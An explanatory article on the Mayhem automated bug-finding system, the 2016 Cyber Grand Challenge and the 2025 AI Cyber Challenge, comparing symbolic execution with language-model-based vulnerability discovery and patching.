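# Thanassis Avgerinos's Mayhem and the language-model bug finders that followed it

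## What was Mayhem, and how did it find and patch flaws on its own?

Mayhem is a computer program that finds security flaws in other programs, proves that the flaws are real and patches them without human help. Specialists call such a program a cyber reasoning system. A group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the first version in 2012. In 2016, a much extended version won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, staged in Las Vegas. Mayhem is older than the large language models that now do similar work. The versions from those years contained no such models and used methods from logic and program analysis.

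Thanassis Avgerinos, a Greek computer scientist who now teaches at the University of Athens, was one of Mayhem's principal developers. His old home page lists a first degree from the National Technical University of Athens and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, where he studied under David Brumley from 2009 to 2014. His thesis was titled *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs*. In July 2014 he founded ForAllSecure with Brumley and Alexandre Rebert, another Carnegie Mellon student. Mayhem was the work of several people. Sang Kil Cha is the first author of the 2012 paper and Avgerinos the second. Avgerinos is the first author of the 2014 paper, and the 2018 paper lists its authors alphabetically. In a retrospective that ForAllSecure published, Brumley says the idea began in his laboratory and traces its earliest roots to 2003.

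### Guessing and solving

A flawed program usually fails on only some inputs, so finding a flaw is largely a matter of finding an input that triggers it. Fuzzing does this by running the program on an enormous number of generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. Good fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary those further. They are fast and need almost no information about how the program works.

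Suppose a program reads one 32-bit number x and crashes only if 3x + 7 = 52. A random guess has a one in 2^32 chance, or about one in 4.3 billion, of causing the crash. A fuzzer running the program a million times a second could try every value in 72 minutes, but if x had 64 bits, it would need more than half a million years. Feedback about which inputs reach new code doesn't help, because a near miss such as x = 14 runs exactly the same instructions as any other wrong value.

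Symbolic execution solves for the input instead of guessing it. The tool runs the program with x left as an unknown, and after the multiplication and the addition it records the result as 3x + 7. At the comparison it records two possible branches, one where 3x + 7 = 52 and one where 3x + 7 ≠ 52. It passes each condition to a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. For the crashing branch the solver immediately returns x = 15. Every later branch adds another condition, and the accumulated list, called the path formula, describes exactly the inputs that follow that path. If the list has no solution, the path is impossible and the tool can drop it. A fuzzer can hardly ever establish that a path is impossible. Ned Williamson, who worked on the contest version, described the difference to Vamosi in the podcast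 episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* as one between quick random guessing and "solving the equation".

The number of paths can quickly become too large to explore in full. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, paths. At one second per path, a single machine would need about twelve days to explore them all, though a person could read the program in a few minutes. Ten more branches multiply the total by about a thousand, and each pass through a loop adds more branches. This growth is known as path explosion, and much of the Mayhem group's published work is about coping with it.

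### The 2012 system

*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) presented a system that works on binaries, the machine-code files that users install, without needing the source code they were compiled from. This lets people check software whose source they have never seen. It also helps determine whether an attacker can exploit a flaw, because that depends on details of memory layout that the source does not show. But the analysis is slower, because binary code has no named variables, types or buffers to reason about. On programs that both could handle, Mayhem took on average 3.4 times as long as AEG, the group's earlier tool for source code.

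The paper's running example is a small web server, orzHttpd. The user starts Mayhem with one command, which marks the data arriving on a network port as attacker-controlled and treats 400 bytes of it as unknown. One process runs the server natively on the processor and tracks which data derive from the input. Whenever it reaches a block of instructions that touches such data, it sends the block to a second process, which translates the instructions into a simpler language and executes them symbolically. The server runs millions of instructions before it can accept its first connection, and none of them has to be executed symbolically. Across 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of instructions never touched input, and skipping symbolic execution for them made the analysis about eight times as fast.

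At each branch that depends on the input, the symbolic process uses the solver to check which sides are possible, then ranks the resulting paths. Paths into new code rank high, and paths where the input affects the address of the next instruction rank highest. The flaw in orzHttpd is in its logging routine, which passes the visitor's text to a printing function as if it were a trusted template. Mayhem produced a working exploit for it in six seconds.

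Much of the paper concerns memory. Earlier tools handled the large number of paths through a program in one of two ways. "Offline" tools follow one real run of the program, solve for an input that would branch off from it, and start again from the beginning. This method, called concolic execution, uses little memory but repeats every instruction before the branch for every path. "Online" tools copy the program's state at each branch and keep all the copies in memory. They repeat nothing, but they become extremely slow once memory fills up.

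Mayhem alternates between online and offline execution, starting online. When memory use reaches a cap, it stops copying program state and suspends a path, saving a checkpoint with the path formula and some replay information while discarding the bulky program state. Once the active paths have finished, it picks a checkpoint, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the saved formula, and runs the program natively on that input to the point of suspension, where symbolic execution resumes. The replay takes some time, but it runs at native speed and doesn't repeat the slow symbolic work. On the Unix utility echo, with six unknown bytes, exploring every path took about 25 seconds fully online and 1,400 seconds fully offline. On MiniShare, a Windows program with a graphical interface, the hybrid mode was ten times faster than the offline mode over an hour.

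A second difficulty with memory is specific to binaries. Programs constantly use input to compute memory addresses. For instance, a program may convert a letter to lower case by using it as the position in a 256-entry table. If the letter is unknown, the address is too. A tool can pick one address, which is quick but misses every path that needs a different one. Or it can allow the address to be any of about four billion memory cells, but then the solver may never finish solving the resulting formula.

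As a compromise, Cha and colleagues made Mayhem fix the address when the program writes and leave it open within a narrow window when the program reads. Mayhem finds the window's edges by binary search, using solver queries to check whether the address can lie below the halfway point, then below the quarter point, and so on. That took about 54 queries per access, so they added a quick estimate of the range beforehand and stored earlier answers for reuse. On one web server, atphttpd, these measures cut the total from 217,179 queries to 242, and the time to find the flaw from 1,841 seconds to 77. Mayhem also simplifies lookup tables by finding runs of entries that fit a straight line. The table for converting letters to lower case has three such runs (leave the value alone, add 32, leave it alone), so its 256 entries shrink to three. If the window is larger than about a thousand entries, Mayhem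 uses a single address, chosen with some care. In the paper's main test, 12 of the 29 programs needed this handling of addresses, and without it Mayhem found no exploit for them in several hours.

Unlike most bug finders of its time, Mayhem reports a bug only when it can produce a working exploit, because a crash may be just a nuisance. When input can affect the address of the next instruction, Mayhem adds conditions to the path formula requiring that the attacker can choose where execution goes and that code of the attacker's choosing would run there. Any solution the solver finds is by construction a working exploit, which Mayhem attaches to its report, so developers have no false alarms to rule out. If there is no solution, Mayhem keeps looking. It can report only the kinds of attack for which someone has written the conditions. In 2012 those were overflows that overwrite the instruction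 address and misuse of formatting templates. Flaws in dynamically allocated memory were future work. Mayhem also did not try to bypass the defences of a modern operating system, which Cha and colleagues expected would stop most of its exploits.

The group tested Mayhem on 29 programs, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows, and it produced an exploit for every one. The fastest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest almost four hours. Two of the flaws, in the Linux programs FreeRadius and Gnugol, were previously unknown. The group had picked programs it knew to be vulnerable, so 29 out of 29 is not a detection rate. For ten of them, Mayhem also started from an input already known to cause a crash and only had to turn the crash into an exploit. The group tried gradually removing that help on six programs. In most of them, there was a point at which removing one more character of the known input could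 leave Mayhem unable to find the flaw within the time limit. The two new flaws are better, though limited, evidence of independent discovery, because Mayhem found them with at most the length of the input as a hint.

### Merging paths

Two years later, *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) addressed path explosion directly. It demonstrates the problem with a seven-line program that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character doubles the number of paths, for a total of 2^100. Mayhem and three other symbolic executors all failed to find the bug within an hour, but with veritesting the search took 47 seconds.

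Veritesting combines paths instead of treating each one as a separate case. Suppose a fragment of code sets y to 42 if x is greater than 1 and to 17 otherwise. Ordinary symbolic execution makes two copies of the program, one for each value of y, and never merges them. Veritesting keeps one copy, in which y equals the expression "42 if x > 1, otherwise 17". In the counting program, the counter becomes one long expression over 100 unknown characters, and a single query determines whether it can equal 75.

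Verification researchers had merged paths in this way before, but on entire programs, where system calls and jumps to computed addresses make merging difficult. Veritesting merges paths only within local sections of code. When the tool reaches a branch that depends on input, it maps the code ahead, unrolls any loops, and marks the places where static reasoning has to stop, such as a system call or the end of the function. It summarises every path up to those places in one formula, then returns to ordinary execution. If any step fails, it forks as before.

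Avgerinos and colleagues built this technique into MergePoint, a system on top of Mayhem, and tested MergePoint with and without veritesting on 1,023 programs from a standard installation of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Each program got 30 minutes.

| 1,023 Debian programs | Without veritesting | With veritesting |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct bugs | 76 | 148 |
| Programs with bugs | 49 | 69 |
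| Average share of code covered | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| New paths per path explored | 13 | 4.6 |
| Share of time spent in the solver | 19% | 63% |
| Paths that timed out | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The last two rows show that following fewer paths gave the solver harder formulas. Veritesting was still better on balance, but coverage fell in 206 programs while it rose in 446, and veritesting missed 13 of the 76 bugs that the plain method had found. It also depended on storing each repeated sub-expression only once. In five-minute runs without this, veritesting covered less code than the plain method.

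The group then ran MergePoint on 33,248 Debian binaries, using the same generic settings for all and less than 15 minutes for each. It found 11,687 distinct bugs in 4,379 programs, counting crashes as distinct if they left different traces of function calls, which is a common but rough measure. In 224 cases, user input had overwritten a saved instruction address, and the group confirmed working exploits for 152. By the time of publication, they had reported 1,043 crashes, none of which Debian's tracker listed as unreproducible, and maintainers had fixed 162. The group did no comparison run on these binaries, so the evidence that veritesting itself helped comes from the smaller set. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, gives larger figures for a Debian study, 13,875 new bugs in 37,391 programs, perhaps from a later or wider run. Both accounts put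 the cost at 28 cents per bug.

The Debian run found more than eleven thousand bugs and produced a confirmed exploit for about one in 77 of them. MergePoint did not repair any of the bugs. The group wrote that finding the right developer and disclosing flaws responsibly now took up most of their time.

### The contest version

DARPA's contest also required systems to patch flaws, and ForAllSecure spent two years extending Mayhem for it. *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018) describes the result. The largest change in how Mayhem searched for flaws was that it no longer relied on symbolic execution alone. Brumley writes that the team had first looked for the best single technique and came to think this was a mistake.

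In the contest version, a fuzzer and the symbolic executor worked on the same program and passed inputs to each other. To see why this helps, suppose the equation from earlier, 3x + 7 = 52, must hold before the program runs a routine that crashes on some odd arrangement of a long text. The fuzzer is unlikely to guess x. The symbolic executor solves for x at once, but the text routine may then have too many paths for it to explore. If it gives the fuzzer an input with x = 15 already in place, the fuzzer can leave x alone and try thousands of variations of the text every second.

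According to Brumley, fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. He adds that each bug was credited only to the technique that made the final discovery, and that the fuzzer often found bugs in code that the symbolic executor had helped it reach. So the figures do not measure what either technique would have found alone.

A later trial on ordinary software also suggests that combining fuzzing with symbolic execution helps. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, an engineer describes running Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool for inspecting binaries. Other people had already fuzzed its main library heavily, and new bug reports had become rare. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found a dozen flaws that received official vulnerability numbers, including three that involved memory corruption. The engineer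 credits the combination, which is plausible, but nobody ran the fuzzer alone for the same 60 hours to check.

In the contest's final, a system demonstrated a flaw by submitting an input called a proof of vulnerability. A team member told Vamosi that, besides causing a crash, this input had to show control over the address of the next instruction and over another register, one of the processor's small internal stores. A separate component of Mayhem tried to turn each crashing input into such a proof. Lu, whose Georgia Tech thesis *Large Language Models for Software Security in the AI Cyber Challenge* summarises the 2018 paper, says that the component did this either by mutating the input or by solving constraints, as in 2012.

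Patching was harder for Mayhem than for a programmer, because Mayhem had only the binary. It prepared two kinds of patch. The general kind, hardening, added protections throughout a program whether or not anyone had found a flaw in it. Brumley compares these protections to seatbelts. One example is a marker value next to a saved address; the program checks the marker before using the address. The specific kind added safety checks after Mayhem found a bug. Lu says these checks tested whether the program was about to access memory at an unusual address. He says Mayhem placed them where it had found that a crash was possible and at other points it picked by rules of thumb.

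Inserting even a short check into a finished binary is difficult because the surrounding instructions refer to one another by position and there is no spare room. Mayhem either replaced the entire function and adjusted all the affected addresses, or overwrote a branch with a jump to a new section containing the check. Such a patch blocks the consequences of the programmer's mistake without correcting the mistake itself. Lu reports that the patching tools also helped to steer the fuzzer. This probably means that the tools, which could rewrite binaries, inserted the probes a fuzzer needs to track which code an input has reached.

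Mayhem also had to check whether a patch broke or slowed the program. It began generating test inputs as soon as a binary arrived, and used them as a record of normal behaviour. It then replayed them on each patched version and compared function and speed. This produced a set of candidates for each program (hardened, specifically patched, or both), each with a measured effect on performance. The original binary always remained an option.

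Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi that installing a patch took the program out of service for the next five-minute round, in which it earned no points. If the patch slowed the program by more than 5% or broke some function, the team kept losing points after that. Rebert recalled that fewer than half of the contest's programs were ever exploited, so a patch often lost points without preventing an attack. One rival team patched everything, and he thought this had hurt its score.

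In effect, Mayhem weighed the certain loss from patching against the probable loss from an attack, which depended on whether an opponent had a working exploit or soon would. It estimated this from indirect signs. Mayhem patched a bug if its own search had found it within two seconds, because others would surely find it too. The contest also notified each system when one of its programs crashed, which showed that someone had found a bug there, though not that they could exploit it. Rebert's team expected some opponents to patch after every such crash. So when Mayhem had a crashing input that it could not turn into an exploit, it sent the input anyway, to try to make the opponent take its own program offline to fix it.

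## What did the 2016 contest pass on to the AI Cyber Challenge?

The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge took place in a Las Vegas hotel on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON. More than 100 teams had signed up, and seven had qualified. They played capture the flag, a game in which every team runs the same set of programs and tries to break into the other teams' copies while protecting its own. People normally play it, but here each team's system played on its own, running on 64 servers that DARPA had supplied, as Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues recall in *Mechanical Phish* (2018). The people who had built the systems watched from couches near the stage and could not connect to the machines or repair them.

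### The 2016 final

The final used 82 custom-made programs, which ran only on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Programs ask their operating system for services through system calls. Linux has more than 300, but DECREE had only seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. Having so few calls mattered because somebody has to write a model of what each one does to unknown data before a symbolic executor can handle it. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, from the same team, compare the 2016 systems to the first self-driving cars, which could race across a desert but would have struggled in a city.

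The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. For each program in each round, a team earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program down or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the team's copy in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the team's own exploit worked against, so an exploit that worked against two of them gave 1.33. A program that nobody could exploit therefore earned 200 points a round even if the team did nothing. A rival's successful attack halved that score, and installing a patch cut it to zero for one round. Rivals could also download the patched version and look for holes in it.

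Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. Xandra came second with 262,036, and Mechanical Phish, built by the Shellphish team from the University of California at Santa Barbara, scored 254,452. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used score data released by DARPA to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. That figure may be somewhat too high, because some exploits that failed against patched programs would have worked against an idle machine. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did a similar calculation, got 255,678, and also put the idle machine third.

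Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem had crashed more than halfway through the contest. According to fuzyll, it was taking too long to receive data and did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. The scores fit this account, since Mayhem's matched the idle machine's in every round from 71 to 94. Mayhem gained its whole advantage over the idle machine in the first 30 rounds. In the last 25 rounds, Xandra made up only about 2,000 points of a 10,000-point deficit, because a machine that had stopped working still collected most of the available points. Brumley does not mention the fault in his 2018 article.

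Mayhem's win is good evidence that a machine could find, exploit and patch flaws for several hours unaided, but weak evidence that Mayhem was the best of the seven systems at finding them. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 82 programs, and no rival exploited more than 11. Mechanical Phish lost the contest because it installed every acceptable patch as soon as the patch was ready. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that if it had patched only the programs it could exploit, it would have scored 271,506, just ahead of Mayhem.

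Mayhem then entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament for people, whose organisers had copied the machine contest's format so that its winner could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, told DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's student team, had 113,555. Brumley, who was also that team's faculty mentor, points out that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. He also recalls that Mayhem took a fraction of a second to produce an exploit for a line of code that the students suspected but could not exploit. Mayhem therefore came close to the weaker expert teams, but in a format designed for machines.

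Shellphish had qualified for both events and ran Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. The system used the players' interactions with each program as starting inputs for its own search. Mechanical Phish found more than half of the vulnerabilities credited to the combined team by building on this human input.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA announced a new contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, which it later ran with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. As in 2016, the systems had to work without human help. This time they had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software, with the source code available, and could use commercial language models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

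A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) describes tight limits of four hours per project, three mid-sized computers and $100 of language-model credits. According to DARPA (2024), the systems together found 22 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real, previously unknown flaw in the database engine SQLite3.

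The fullest account of the August 2025 final is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. It draws on the contest's database and all seven finalists' code, though the leader of the winning team, members of two other finalist teams and some of the organisers helped write it. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for about 143 hours. The scored challenges came from 24 C and Java projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, in which the organisers planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In a third of the challenges a flaw could be anywhere in the project, while in the rest the systems had to examine a particular set of changes.

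A proof of vulnerability earned one to two points and a patch three to six. Judging whether an alert from a code-scanning tool was genuine earned up to one more point. A system could also link a proof, patch and alert as belonging to the same flaw, which earned up to seven points if every link was right and lost up to seven if any was wrong. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a system's score on a challenge. At 40% accuracy, it lost 13% of its points there.

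DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. (DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, so some of its material gives lower percentages.) The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

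DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of links, so it is not the price of finding and fixing a flaw. The same slides give a total bill of $359,000, of which $82,000 was spent on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws that DARPA announced, planted and real, gives about $5,000 each. That figure overstates what one system would need to spend, because seven teams were paying to find many of the same flaws.

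Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with its system Atlantis, which scored 392.8 points. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup (219.4), and the US-Korean firm Theori came third with RoboDuck (210.7). Fourth to seventh place went to the teams All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (153.7), Shellphish (135.9), 42-b3yond-6ug (105.0) and Lacrosse (9.6).

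Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of seven phases and RoboDuck's after the fourth. The likely trigger was a challenge based on the network analyser Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, says in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that the team found a serious bug in its system six hours before the deadline and was up at five in the morning fixing it. Mayhem had won in 2016 despite stalling, but in 2025 a system that stopped submitting scored no more points.

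| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Software | 82 custom-made programs, as binaries | 24 open-source projects, as source code |
| Resources per team | 64 servers | $85,000 of computing, $50,000 of model credits |
| Proof of a flaw | A working exploit | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Checks on a patch | Rivals' exploits, function, speed, memory use | All teams' proofs, functional tests |
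| Attacks between teams | Yes | No |
| Result for an idle machine | About third place | Zero points |
| Winner | Mayhem | Atlantis |

### What carried over

Theori calls the AI Cyber Challenge a "spiritual successor" to the Cyber Grand Challenge, as do Zhang and colleagues. DARPA had shown in 2016 that it could run a contest in which machines did the whole job. The phrase fits the new contest's rules well, because DARPA kept the three main requirements: the systems must work without human help, prove each flaw with an input that a referee can run, and produce patches that pass tests.

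The second requirement surprised some competitors who had been there in 2016. Team Atlanta, writing just after the semifinal, says it had expected the new contest to favour language models and static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. It spent months preparing for that before learning that a proof of vulnerability again meant an input that triggers the flaw. Constructing such an input is much harder than spotting suspicious code, but a fuzzer that finds a flaw almost always has one already. The team therefore turned back towards fuzzing. The standard of proof was lower than in 2016, when a system had to show that an attacker could take control. Now a crash or other detectable fault was enough.

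The AI Cyber Challenge set a higher standard for patches than the 2016 contest. Team Atlanta points out that in 2016, general protections such as marker values could defeat an exploit without anyone knowing where the flaw was. Such protections would not have helped in 2025, because a program that halts when the marker changes has still crashed. A patch had to remove the flaw and keep the software working, including on tests hidden from the teams. One of Team Atlanta's semifinal patches stopped the crash and passed all the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

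DARPA dropped the part of the 2016 contest that had rewarded idleness. Teams no longer attacked one another or earned points for keeping programs running. Instead, the organisers planted flaws and scored teams largely on those. fuzyll had identified the lack of such a fixed standard as the weakness of the 2016 final, although there is no evidence that DARPA took the idea from fuzyll. Team Atlanta complained that in 2016, systems that mostly reacted to events had tended to outscore those that fixed bugs.

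Some of the technology the two contests shared was developed outside both. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, a fuzzer that builds on inputs that reach new code, already existed when Shellphish built its entry for the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round, and it became the core of Mechanical Phish's search for bugs. By 2025, all seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists were running fuzzers in parallel, and some had added AFL's successor, AFL++. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, had an even larger role. In the semifinal, the organisers had set up each project separately, which took a great deal of engineering. For the final they adopted OSS-Fuzz, adding projects to it where necessary. The systems could then use each project's existing harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs into the code under test.

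DARPA published the patches and exploits that the machines produced in the 2016 final, and Team Atlanta drew on Cyber Grand Challenge programs when it built a benchmark for its new system. Shellphish also released all of Mechanical Phish, which had placed third. As of January 2017, Shellphish was the only team to have released its whole system, so other researchers could build on Mechanical Phish but not on Mayhem. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA made publication a condition of the prize money.

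The easiest links to trace between the two contests are people. Team Atlanta says that many of its members had worked on finding and exploiting bugs for Crspy, which finished last in the 2016 final. Shellphish reached both finals, and Yan Shoshitaishvili, first author of the article on Mechanical Phish, was one of the team's contacts for Zhang and colleagues' study. Trail of Bits was not a 2016 finalist. Michael Brown, who represented it on the DARPA podcast, said he had been working on AI for security for about seven years, which puts his start around 2018.

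One person, Tyler Nighswander, connects Mayhem directly to a finalist, Theori. He wrote the 2018 paper on the contest version of Mayhem with Avgerinos and five others. Representing Theori on the same podcast, he said he had been "part of the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016". Theori likewise says that it has members from the winning team, but it does not say that they brought any of Mayhem's code or methods with them. Its own system, RoboDuck, was designed differently. Theori called fuzzing and symbolic execution "exciting and versatile", but decided that the contest's format and limits on computing favoured using language models to get more out of such methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, RoboDuck relied more heavily on autonomous language-model agents than any other finalist. Team Atlanta is the only finalist they credit with concolic execution, the technique most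 closely related to Mayhem's central one.

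## How do Mayhem's symbolic methods compare with language models?

Mayhem turned a program into logical conditions and solved them. A language model takes the program's code as text and produces a description of a likely flaw or an input meant to trigger one. The two approaches have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| | Mayhem, 2012–2016 | Bug finders using language models, 2024–2026 |
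|---|---|---|
| Works from | The binary alone | Usually source code, often with a harness |
| Kinds of flaw | Those for which someone has written exact conditions | Any that the model can recognise, including errors of logic and timing |
| Proof | A working exploit | An input that makes the program fail, if the system runs one |
| False alarms | Almost none | Many, unless the system tests each report |
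| Obstacles in large programs | Path explosion and hard formulas | Cost, and accuracy that drops as the amount of code grows |
| Patches | Extra checks in the binary | Changes to the source code |

### Checking an answer

When the solver returns x = 15 for the condition 3x + 7 = 52, anyone can check the answer by putting 15 into the equation. Finding a solution may take hours, but checking it takes a single pass through the conditions. Mayhem also wrote the requirements of a successful attack into the formula, so any solution was an exploit.

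This guarantee applies to the formula, which can differ from the program. A tool may have modelled a system call wrongly, or chosen one of several possible memory addresses, as Mayhem did for memory writes. If the solver finds an input, running the program on it soon exposes the mistake, but a wrong answer of "no solution" is harder to catch because there is no input to test.

A language model's report has no formula behind it. Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, write that models can reason about code without a solver but are "inherently probabilistic". A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and a persuasive explanation may rest on a misread line. To check the report, someone has to build an input and run the program on it. They usually compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when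 it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Without these checks, the program might keep running after the error.

### A flaw that depends on timing

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan described testing OpenAI's o3 without giving it tools or a way to run code. He gave it about 3,300 lines of source code from ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and told it to look for "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program goes on using memory that it has released. He was testing whether o3 could find one that he had already found by hand, and the code he supplied was enough to understand that flaw.

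In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false alarms, though these figures add up to 102 rather than 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs.

But the output from those longer runs also included a report of a flaw that Heelan had not known about. ksmbd lets two connections share one session, which includes a record of the user. If the first connection logs off while the second is still writing a file, ksmbd waits only for the first connection's requests to finish before releasing the user record. The second connection may still be using the record, and an attacker could exploit that to run code inside the kernel.

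This kind of flaw is hard to find with a tool that examines one path at a time. A path formula covers only the inputs, but here the same inputs can be harmless or disastrous depending on the order in which the connections' steps run, so the tool would have to treat that order as another unknown. Even with a single path through each connection's code, two connections of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. A reader of the source can skip this enumeration by asking whether anything stops one connection from releasing a record that another is using, a question that o3's report answered correctly.

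From the new report, Heelan also realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer to the user record after releasing the record, but another connection could use the record between those two steps. When he went back to o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some contained the same mistake and others did not.

Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, so someone had to read dozens of worthless reports for each good one. He doubted that he would have read them all carefully enough to notice the better fix. His figures are now out of date, but they are a useful baseline for a model working from the text alone.

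### Putting a model in the solver's place

Hybrid fuzzing pairs a fuzzer with a symbolic tool, as Mayhem did in 2016. HyLLfuzz, which Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury (2024) present in *Large Language Model assisted Hybrid Fuzzing*, keeps the fuzzer but replaces the symbolic tool with a language model.

When the fuzzer stops reaching new code, HyLLfuzz picks a branch that the fuzzer has not entered and an input that came close. It runs the program on that input and extracts only the statements that affect the branch. A conventional tool would translate these statements into logic, but HyLLfuzz gives them to the model in C, along with the condition for entering the branch, and asks it to change the input to meet that condition. In one example, a text-processing routine required a four-digit hexadecimal code between D800 and DBFF, and the fuzzer's input contained 8879. The model supplied a code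 in that range, and the fuzzer continued from there.

Meng and colleagues report that HyLLfuzz covered 40–50% more branches than leading hybrid fuzzers, and that its solving steps were 4 to 19 times faster. It also needs no hand-written models of system calls and libraries, which are among the most laborious parts of a symbolic executor. But it needs source code, and the language model's answers may be wrong. Meng and colleagues argue that near-correct inputs are often good enough for fuzzing. This makes sense because the fuzzer runs every suggestion anyway, so a bad one wastes little time. However, covering more branches doesn't necessarily mean finding more flaws, and a branch may still be reachable when the model gives no answer.

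In *Agentic Concolic Execution*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents most of the symbolic executor's job, including describing the conditions along a path in ordinary language. On 12 real programs, their prototype covered 115–233% more code than established symbolic executors such as KLEE. Each test case cost about $0.21 on average, according to the project's page, *ConcoLLMic*.

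A model can also help a solver without replacing it. In *Symbolon*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite programs so that KLEE could handle them better. One example comes from libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. The image file stores its number of directory entries as a 16-bit value, and the program loops once for each entry. If that value is unknown, KLEE has to consider every possible count up to 65,535. The test file was only 300 bytes long and, after 14 bytes of fixed fields, had room for at most 23 entries of 12 bytes each, so the model replaced the open-ended loop with one of fixed length. It also removed a multiplication that produced hard formulas and a print statement that had no effect on the rest of the code.

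Such changes can alter what a program does, so Zhu and colleagues use the rewritten version only to generate inputs, then run those on the original. In an hour on libtiff, the method covered 1,660 lines instead of 1,251. Across 32 programs, coverage averaged 3.69 times that of KLEE alone, and the solver took less than a hundredth of the time per query. The method also helped find 21 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel. Path explosion and hard formulas therefore remained serious obstacles for symbolic tools in 2026, but a tool that overcame some of them could still find new flaws in heavily tested code.

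### What the 2025 finalists kept

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge ran fuzzers and checked their patches by rerunning the input that had triggered the bug. They varied widely in how much they relied on language models.

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, Atlantis, which included three separate bug finders, one for C, one for Java and one, called Multilang, for both. The C system ran several fuzzers side by side because each did well on different programs, and merged the useful inputs they found. It used language models mainly to write starting inputs and vary existing ones. Multilang made fewer changes to how a project was compiled and used models more heavily. The teams deliberately shared little code between the systems so that one failure would not stop the rest.

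Team Atlanta describes three levels of trust in models. At the lowest, a model filled gaps in an ordinary fuzzer. At the middle level, a model guessed at details such as the format of a program's input. Atlantis treated these guesses as hints, so a wrong one could waste time but not make the results incorrect. At the highest level, agents explored a project by themselves and wrote inputs meant to trigger particular flaws. Before submitting any input, Atlantis ran it in a copy of the contest's environment. If the task was to examine a set of changes, Atlantis also checked that the input did not crash the version before those changes.

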